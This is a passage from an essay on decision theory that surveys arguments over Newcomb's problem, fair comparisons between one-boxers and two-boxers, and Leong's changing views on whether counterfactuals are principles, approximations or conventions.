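Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), tries to resolve the dispute. He begins with a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the second box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is rich because of the observer's preference, and he would be richer if he took both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If Omega looks for a property of the brain that one-boxers tend to have, people with this property keep getting the opportunity to win $1,000,000, and people without it don't. Wells holds that we can infer who chose better from their winnings only if they had an equal opportunity to succeed.

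The comparison with eye colour has two weaknesses. Green would gain nothing by switching to one box, whereas nearly everyone who takes one box from Omega finds a million. Wells also assumes that people in Bluecomb know their eye colour, and he grants that EDT therefore tells them to take both boxes. An agent facing Omega doesn't know whether she has the brain property, so a follower of EDT can agree that Blue is foolish and still take one box herself.

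Wells's main case is harder to dismiss, because the opportunities are equal. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000.

A predictor has foreseen what you will do, and she controls a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and she foresees that you will take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and she foresees that you will pay. In the other two cases, she tosses a coin to set the light. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

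Suppose the predictor never errs and the light is on. If you pay for the box, she foresaw it, and the box must hold the cheque. If you take it for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off, so EDT assigns these values:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

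A follower of EDT who looks at the light will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. Beforehand, she would rather take it for free, and she knows she won't if she looks. So she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a month on average. The same coin fills the box for a follower of CDT, but she keeps the $2,000, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a month.

One could object that the follower of EDT loses money only because she can't bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain the difference between them.

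In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT given the same opportunities. He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in all of them. He also claims to have a case in which followers of CDT end up poorer despite equal opportunities. If he is right, equalising opportunities doesn't favour CDT in general.

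### Could the two-boxer have had a million?

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also questions whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. A certain pattern of brain activity always comes before a decision to vote for McCain, and if the chip detects it, Black will make Jones choose Obama instead. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

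Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always comes before a decision to press M, Black adds $1,000,000 to whatever Jones gets, whichever button he presses. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which pressing M corresponds to taking one box. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that he could have had a million:

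- Jones had an opportunity to press M, since nobody would have stopped him.
- He had no opportunity to press M without getting the million, because Black was ready to prevent that, just as he was ready to prevent a vote for McCain.
- So he had an opportunity to get the million.

A two-boxer can reply that whether Jones had an opportunity depends on what would have happened if he had chosen differently and everything his choice doesn't cause had stayed the same. The chip had detected nothing, so M would have paid nothing. Ahmed accepts that this is one meaning of "opportunity". But the chip had detected nothing in the voting case either, so in this sense Jones could have voted for McCain. Two-boxers who give this reply must therefore deny that Black took away Jones's opportunity to do so. Some will be happy to deny it, because Black never did anything to him.

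Ahmed doubts that lacking an opportunity in this sense is always an excuse. He cites a case of MacAskill's in which one box holds a stick of gum. The closed box holds a wish that would save a million dying children, but only if the predictor foresaw that you would take that box alone. Ahmed thinks we could reasonably blame someone who took both boxes, and most people probably would blame them. But the gum is worth so little that the slightest doubt about whether the choice can affect the closed box would be reason enough to leave the gum, and the blame may come from that doubt.

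Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* expresses a similar suspicion about intuitions on both sides. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, keeps touching electrical outlets that scan the brains of people who approach. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they do and shocks them slightly more if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it plays a tune if they touch it and does nothing if they don't. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicted, so Causey gets shocked all day, while cats walk past unharmed.

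Professor Evidentia follows EDT and wants to spare her visitor pain. A device gave the visitor 20 shocks last week if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't shock her today. Evidentia therefore reaches for a stun gun. The visitor remembers what happened last week and begs her to stop, but Evidentia covers her ears, because learning whether the visitor received the 20 shocks would remove her reason to fire.

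Both professors seem absurd. Elga thinks their situations have the same structure and that our intuitions are wrong about at least one of them. This may be because we suspect that the outlets are ordinary and the device is a smoke detector. He concludes that each side should explain why the intuitions against it are so tempting.

### Identical pasts

Leong describes a choice between two boxes, one containing an item worth 5 units of utility and the other an item worth 10. Almost everyone would say that choosing the second box is better by 5, but it is less obvious what makes the two counterfactuals comparable.

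One answer is that the agent and its surroundings are alike until the choice, so only the choice can explain the difference of 5. But if the past determines the choice, even this easy comparison needs a small miracle just before it.

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are fixed before the agent chooses. If we compare only agents with identical pasts, they face the same contents, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Leong notes that this standard would exclude almost every theory except causal decision theory. One-boxers are therefore unlikely to accept it as a neutral test.

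Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops a looser version that doesn't require any two individuals to share a past. Chloe, a two-boxer, tells Erica, a one-boxer, that they should compare their average winnings over many games in which the box is full equally often. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. The averages are:

| | Box full in 90% of games, as for one-boxers | Box full in 10% of games, as for two-boxers |
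|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe compares the two figures within each column, as a careful researcher compares healthy people with healthy people and cancer patients with cancer patients. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

Erica reminds Chloe of a game with a black door and a white door. The predictor, who is right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind the door she expects the player *not* to choose. Someone who always chooses black makes $20 a game on average, but would have made $80 by always choosing white in the same games, and the same is true with the colours reversed. Both choices therefore fail Chloe's test, although the player has to make one of them. Chloe revises her test more than once and finally decides that rational people are distinguished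 by how much wealth they *create*, which may differ from how much they end up with.

### Equal information

A second answer is that agents can be compared fairly if they know the same things before they choose. Leong suggests that this standard could justify EDT. Erica holds a version of it, in which two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

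This approach easily handles the choice between 5 and 10. Both agents see the same two boxes and know what is in them, and their brains can differ without a miracle. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer and a two-boxer are also comparable, because they know the same rules and neither can see into the closed box. The one-boxer then gets $999,000 more if the predictor never errs.

The standard also lets Erica resist an argument that Gallow credits to Gibbard and Harper. In an earlier game with transparent boxes, Fred saw a million dollars in one box and took only that box, while Erica saw that hers was empty. Fred ended up richer, but even Erica thinks he was wrong to leave the $1,000. She can say so without giving up her argument from riches, because she and Fred had different evidence.

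But the aspirin trial would still be misleading if nobody knew who had cancer. As one reader of Leong's post pointed out, it would seem fair only until somebody checked. A two-boxer can make the same objection to comparing two agents who are equally ignorant of what is in their boxes.

The best reply is that the aspirin went to healthy people only because of how the researcher chose the groups. The next patient to take an aspirin has no reason to expect good health from it, while the next person to take one box has reason to expect a million. Equal information is therefore a sensible standard for someone who wants to know what to expect from an act, but a follower of CDT wants to know what the act will cause.

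### What the model allows

A reader named Vojta suggested to Leong that two scenarios be defined as comparable, given a model and a series of observations, if both are possible in the model and consistent with the observations. On this view, comparability depends on how somebody represents the world, and counterfactuals make sense only if the model leaves something uncertain.

If an agent is choosing between a box worth 5 and a box worth 10, and we don't know how it decides, it could take either, so we can compare the two scenarios. If we add that the agent always maximises utility, it can't take the 5, and there is nothing to compare. Vojta thinks that most people, if asked about the 5, would drop that assumption without saying so.

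Vojta describes two models of Newcomb's problem. A typical reader of the forum imagines that a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could deliberate, decide to take one box and find a million in it, so the options are comparable. A typical follower of CDT uses a model in which people like her find the box empty and one-boxers find it full, so the options aren't comparable. Leong thought this described both sides accurately.

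The definition doesn't determine which of these models is right or, in some cases, which scenarios to compare. If Omega sometimes errs, an agent who hasn't yet chosen can regard all four results in the payoff table as possible. A one-boxer with a full box is then comparable both to a two-boxer with an empty box, as one-boxers want, and to a two-boxer with a full box, as two-boxers want. If Omega never errs, only the first comparison remains, and it favours one-boxing. A two-boxer will object that the model excludes the scenario she was asking about.

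### The result of the choice or its circumstances

If an agent's state determines its choice, no trial can match two agents on everything except what they choose. Each side therefore has to say which differences matter. Medical researchers try to match patients on their health before treatment but not on its effects, because aspirin would seem useless if they compared only people who were in equal pain afterwards.

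Two-boxers treat the contents of the box like the patients' health before the trial, as something a fair comparison must match. Wells explains an agent's "circumstance" as how the things she cares about do or don't depend *causally* on what she does now. This makes the contents part of the circumstances by definition, so one-boxers needn't accept that a fair comparison must match them. Followers of FDT treat the contents as part of what the choice results in. Followers of EDT can say that agents need matching only on what they know, without calling the contents a result.

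Many one-boxers can't altogether reject the demand that we compare only matched agents, because they rely on it elsewhere. Leong points out that people often defend smoking in the lesion problem by saying we can't compare people predisposed to cancer with people who aren't. He asks why a two-boxer can't make the same objection to comparing agents who face a full box with agents who face an empty one.

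Researchers usually avoid the mistake in the aspirin trial by assigning the treatment at random, and we can imagine doing this with Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega scans many people and fills their boxes based on its predictions. We then toss a coin for each person to decide whether they take one box or both. The two groups should have full boxes about equally often, so those who take both will be about $1,000 richer on average. Now suppose we toss the coins before the scan, and use them to assign each person to one of two courses, one that reliably turns people into one-boxers and one that reliably turns them into two-boxers. If Omega predicts perfectly, the one-boxers get $1,000,000 each and the two-boxers get $1,000.

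Neither side has reason to dispute these results. A one-boxer will say that nobody in the first trial was choosing, since a coin, not the mind Omega had examined, determined the act. A two-boxer will treat the course in the second trial like a contract signed before the prediction. She would gladly enrol, but would still maintain that taking both boxes is better once Omega has filled them.

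## Whether the practice is a principle, an approximation or a convention

People who answer "$5" in the ten-dollar case don't describe the mind that would have chosen B. They might be following a principle, if nothing else about that mind could change the reward. They might be approximating, if a full description would take too long and hardly change the answer. Or they might be following a convention about how to read such puzzles. All three explanations fit "$5", so we need another case to tell them apart.

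Suppose Omega, a predictor that never errs, examines Nina before she chooses A or B. It puts $10 in an envelope for her if it foresees A and $5 if it foresees B, and it takes out $1 if it finds her nervous. A friend has promised her another $5.50 if she chooses B. Nina is calm and inclined to choose A, which would bring her $10. If the counterfactual Nina who chooses B is also calm, she gets $10.50, and B is better by 50 cents. If she is nervous, she gets $9.50, and A is better by 50 cents.

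### A principle about rewards

When a reward is choice-determined, the grouping argument shows that we lose nothing by leaving out the rest of the mind. This result is exact and doesn't depend on how hard the minds are to describe or what readers expect.

Nina's reward depends on her nerves as well as her choice. We could treat her calmness as part of her circumstances and compare her only with other calm people. Among them, everyone who chooses A gets $10 and everyone who chooses B gets $10.50, so Nina should choose B. We don't need to know why a calm person would choose B.

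But we first had to decide that Nina would still be calm. Somebody who thinks only a nervous person would sell her choice for $5.50 will let Nina's nerves vary with her choice, and advise A. The principle can't settle this disagreement, because it applies only after we have decided what may vary. Followers of CDT and FDT disagree in the same way about whether Omega's prediction may vary.

People who let the prediction change can still disagree about what else changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood about her own procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A. Such agents are possible, so the supposition isn't contradictory. They may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that would matter. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they assume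 that a follower of FDT is certain she follows it and stays certain whatever she supposes. In an ordinary choice-determined problem, either supposition gives the same payoff. In Nina's case the payoffs could differ, because the kind of agent who chooses B might be nervous.

What a counterfactual should vary may also depend on why we are asking. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, argues that we should distinguish counterfactuals used for control from counterfactuals used for reasoning about evidence. On this view, accounts like Lewis's run into trouble because they use one relation for both. Working out what Omega must have found in a B-chooser's head is reasoning from evidence, but a two-boxer is asking about control. A defender of the principle therefore needs a reason to use the evidential answer when deciding.

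### An approximation to a consistent world

In January 2019, Leong defended the strongest form of the approximation view. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* he wrote that if we care about what could have been, we must eventually relate our claims to consistent counterfactuals, because an inconsistent model describes nothing that could have been. That September he gave an example of an act-only change standing in for a consistent one. Pretending that somebody magically turns left at the last moment is nearly the same as supposing that the universe was always slightly different, so that the person was always going to turn left, and that this difference never affected anything else.

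On this view, we leave out the different mind only to save effort. This gives Nina reasonable advice for some bonuses. If her friend had promised $1, B would have brought at most $6, and we could recommend A without thinking about her nerves. With a bonus of $8, B would have brought at least $12. But at $5.50, the uncertainty about her nerves is larger than the difference between the options. We would have to go back to the consistent alternative and ask what history would have led someone like Nina to choose B, and whether it would have made her nervous. Someone who follows the principle and has already classed her calmness as a circumstance wouldn't look into this.

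The practice can be approximately right only if there is a correct answer for it to approximate. The error bound limits how far the reward can vary across a range of minds, but it doesn't determine the range. Leong never specified how similar the replacement procedure must be to the original, so there are many consistent alternatives in which Nina chooses B. She is calm in some and nervous in others, and we can't measure the error of the practice until we know which alternative it is meant to match.

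Leong's other suggestion was to forget information about the agent "that doesn't affect the outcome". The timetable shows which information that is for the commuter, and Omega's rule shows it in the ten-dollar case. But for Nina, we would have to know how her nerves are connected to her choice before we could tell whether it was safe to forget them. A reader of Leong's later *Decisions* (2022) points out that forgetting something also turns you into a different, more ignorant agent, so choosing what to forget amounts to choosing whose decision to follow. If that is right, forgetting information also involves imagining another mind.

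By September 2019, Leong no longer insisted that every other kind of counterfactual gets its meaning from consistent ones. He compared counterfactuals to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one until none of the originals remained. Whether it is still the same ship depends on which definition is useful, and he now thought the same was true of counterfactuals. The universe contains only what happens, and we construct the alternatives to answer questions. We use consistent counterfactuals to answer the especially common question of which states of the world fit what we know.

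One of his reasons was that an agent may need to evaluate options before it knows which are consistent. A utility maximiser can't take an inferior option, but it has to compare the options to find out which are inferior. A way of assigning values to all of them, including the contradictory ones, would be useful.

As an example, Leong imagined a record with three entries: the mouse is alive, the cat is alive, and the cat is dead. In ordinary logic, the contradiction about the cat lets us prove that the mouse is dead. But if a computer stores the record and looks up the mouse, it finds only "alive". We could rank such records by looking up the entries we care about, although no possible world matches a contradictory record. Leong then asked why anybody should care which record is best, unless it represents a consistent situation. He suspected there might be another reason but couldn't yet give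 one. Until someone does, a defender of the approximation view can reply that the record is useful only when its mouse entry matches a world that could exist.

### A convention about reading the problem

Two months later, Leong gave a different explanation. He had found that erasure didn't tell him which fact to drop in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and he attributed this to social convention. *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019) examines the sentences people use to state such problems. Some seem to hold in every alternative, while others may describe only the actual case.

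His simplest example is the difference between "the first box always contains $1000" and "the first box contains $1000". The word "always" suggests that the money is there whatever the agent chooses. Without it, the sentence could be about this box today. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would have been right about any choice. But if an infallible source tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly, that might guarantee only the prediction of the choice you actually make, and leave open what Omega would have done if you had chosen differently.

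Leong also thinks an opening such as "the game works as follows" signals that the rules hold in every alternative, because players normally try to win within the rules and don't expect the rules to change with their choices.

The first version in his last pair, "The box in front of you contains $1 million", is ambiguous. If it holds in every alternative, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and Omega has made a mistake. The second version says that the box contains either $0 or $1 million, and that in this case it contains $1 million. The first of these statements would be pointless if it described only the actual case, so readers take it to cover all the alternatives and take the second to cover only this one. The imagined two-boxer can then face an empty box and get $1,000. So the rewording can change the value of two-boxing by $1 million, although both versions describe the same box with the same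 contents.

Leong saw that this cast doubt on his earlier method. Perhaps we needn't work out which fact to erase, because the wording already shows which facts hold everywhere. Or perhaps the wording is ambiguous, so there is no correct fact to erase and somebody has to restate the problem.

Ordinary counterfactuals sometimes have the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* considers what would be true if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. Neither "Bizet would be Italian" nor "Verdi would be French" seems true, although some logical principles require one of them to be. It is more tempting to say that Bizet might be Italian and Verdi might be French. A speaker who wants a definite answer can say whose nationality to keep, just as someone who asks about a two-boxer in front of a visible million can say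 whether to keep the million or Omega's accuracy.

One reader objected that the sentences in each pair are equivalent, because there is only one world and nothing in it could have been otherwise. He also saw no difference between the closed and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. Leong largely shared the intuition about one world, but thought we can still construct meaningful counterfactuals in our picture of it, though not uniquely. The reader's objection supports the convention view. If the actual world contains no alternatives, it can't determine which alternative a sentence is about, and the speaker's intentions are an obvious candidate for what does.

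Under the convention view, we would advise Nina by asking how people understand her story. Most readers would probably take "Nina is calm" to hold whichever letter she picks, so they would recommend B. But if the story had said "the envelope in front of Nina contains $10", some readers would keep that fixed too. On that reading, B would seem to bring $15.50, and Nina should choose it even if the bonus were only one cent. That is hard to accept, since Omega will fill the envelope the same way however we phrase the story.

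### Can a convention tell us what to do?

Leong recognised the problem. Counterfactuals determine which decisions count as good, and surely a decision isn't good just because of how people talk. He only hinted at an answer, by linking to a comment in which Demski compared counterfactuals to probabilities. People who call probability subjective still require your probabilities to fit together, so you can't think that rain and dry weather are each 70% likely. Demski suggests that counterfactuals may likewise be subjective and still have to meet "significant coherence constraints".

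He leans towards requiring counterfactuals to be consistent with evidential predictions. He describes this as a version of a very basic constraint, that if you suppose you did what you actually did, you should get what actually happened. He also thinks people invented counterfactuals instead of discovering them. He compares them to utility functions, which don't match people's actual preferences very well but are useful for thinking about what we would prefer after reflection, and which we can abandon if we find something better.

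How much Demski's constraint excludes depends on when we apply it. Once Nina has chosen A and received $10, everybody agrees that A brought $10, and the constraint doesn't limit what we can say about B. We could instead apply it before she chooses, to whichever act she turns out to perform. If she expects $15.50 from B and then chooses B, she will get $10.50 at most, so the constraint rules out that expectation. But it then also rules out the way a follower of CDT imagines the act she doesn't expect to perform, so a two-boxer won't regard the constraint as neutral. Leong raised a similar worry when he told Demski that he could think of one definition that made the constraint nearly trivial and another that made it essentially circular.

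In another forum discussion, a commenter defended a similar view by proposing a test. We could write programs that face Omega, let Omega simulate them perfectly, and see that the one-boxing programs end up richer. The commenter concluded that the alternatives are imaginary but the problem is real, and that we can think about it in advance, as we do when building bridges. Someone else replied that a program can't choose its own design, so we can only ask which programs do well, not what a given program should do. The two disagree about what the experiment means for an agent, but both expect the same programs to win. Convention can settle which game we are talking about, and Leong's pairs show that people often need to settle it. But once somebody has built the game, the payouts no longer depend on how we describe it.

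### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (June 2021), Leong still regarded counterfactuals as tools that people construct. But he denied that they are purely a human invention, because evolution shaped how we construct them. He had also come to think that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. At the start of 2022, he offered $1,000 for the best post about this idea and $100 for the best short one.

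His argument begins by rejecting David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. If they aren't, counterfactuals must be at least partly our own construction. Perhaps they are built into the way we understand the world, in which case we can only describe them from the inside. Or perhaps we adopted them because they are useful. But to show that they are useful, we have to imagine using other ways of thinking and how each would work in various circumstances, and both steps already rely on counterfactuals.

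Leong considers the objection that we might need counterfactuals to *justify* using them, but not to understand what they are. A machine could follow the right rules for manipulating symbols without having the concept of a counterfactual. He replies that we still couldn't understand what the machine was doing, because even "if given this string of symbols, do that" relies on the idea of a possible input.

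Some readers thought Leong was making too much of this circularity. One said that every attempt to justify knowledge eventually relies on itself, so counterfactuals aren't special. Leong answered that he doesn't find the same circularity in our understanding of chairs. Whether or not counterfactuals are special, his argument raises a difficulty for the convention view. To find out which convention is best, we have to compare what would happen under each, and that comparison already requires some way of imagining alternatives.

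In the winning post, the forum user tailcalled tries to avoid part of the circle by arguing that counterfactuals are made up but causation is real. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different genes, and some leave more descendants than others. Nobody has to imagine what a different gene would do, because another organism has it. Organisms that reason well about causes tend to reproduce more, so people inherited the habit. This replaces a claim about how we ought to reason with a description of which reasoners become common.

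Tailcalled also sketches a proof that applies to computer programs. Suppose two programs differ only in that one follows CDT in more of its decisions. The one that follows it more often will do better on average, given that:

- the program affects the world only through its outputs;
- it has unlimited computing power;
- its designer cares only about consequences.

Tailcalled grants that none of these assumptions is realistic. The assumption about outputs matters most here, because Omega reads the program itself. Tailcalled agrees that a program whose code is public might face problems like Newcomb's, where CDT fails. So the proof supports counterfactuals that change only the act, but only where nobody examines the agent's mind. Evolution may not have favoured such counterfactuals everywhere either, since people have presumably always tried to guess each other's intentions.

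One commenter objected that we can't say one decision theory outperforms another without already relying on a decision theory. Tailcalled had acknowledged that some circularity might return in this way. Leong held both that counterfactuals make sense only from within and that evolution grounds them, and he warned tailcalled not to assume that these views exclude each other. He thought it would be difficult to describe evolution without using counterfactuals. For example, when we say that a gene spread because it helped its owners, we seem to mean that they would have done worse without it.

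### Leong's later view

Leong's *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022) suggested a way to accept the circularity. Suppose we use CDT to compare decision theories, conclude that FDT is better, and switch. This seems self-defeating, because we relied on a theory we then rejected. Leong treats the switch as part of reaching a *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their principles and judgments until they fit together. Relying on a rejected theory isn't ideal, but we have to start reasoning from somewhere.

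The next month Leong turned against the convention view. He might once have said that Omega's accuracy defines Newcomb's problem, so anyone who drops it is discussing a different problem. He now thought this could describe how people use counterfactuals but not settle which ones they should use. He traced the confusion to determinism. If only one choice was ever possible, we have to find a new meaning for "best choice", and there may be no neat way to do so. He hoped that studying how evolution led us to want both a shared past and an accurate Omega would help us combine these demands.

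In *Decisions* (December 2022), Leong again recommended consistent counterfactuals for problems like Newcomb's, though with more modest arguments than in 2019. At least part of the past has to change with the choice, and he knew of no good way to change only some of it. A fixed past was useful mainly because it made comparisons easy to defend, and we lose that advantage once any relevant part of the past changes, so we may as well change everything that a consistent story requires. Leong admits that this isn't conclusive, but thinks that at worst it will be a "productive error". In the transparent problem, he still takes "you see $1 million" to describe only the actual case, which allows the imagined two-boxer to see an empty box.

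Leong then pictures an agent outside all the universes, who looks at one universe for each choice and picks the universe with the highest utility. He argues that this second agent's choice doesn't bring back the original puzzle, because Omega predicts only the agent inside the universe, so the outside agent's past can't affect the boxes. We can therefore imagine, he says, that the outside agent's choice is free in the ordinary sense. He doubts that we could ever do without this ordinary idea of choosing, because we would need some idea of choice to pick a replacement.

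An outside agent could easily choose between the universes in Newcomb's problem, because one contains $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. To choose for Nina, it would need to know whether the person who chooses B is calm or nervous. Leong sets aside the question of how to construct the universes, so his outside agent can't advise her until somebody else answers it.
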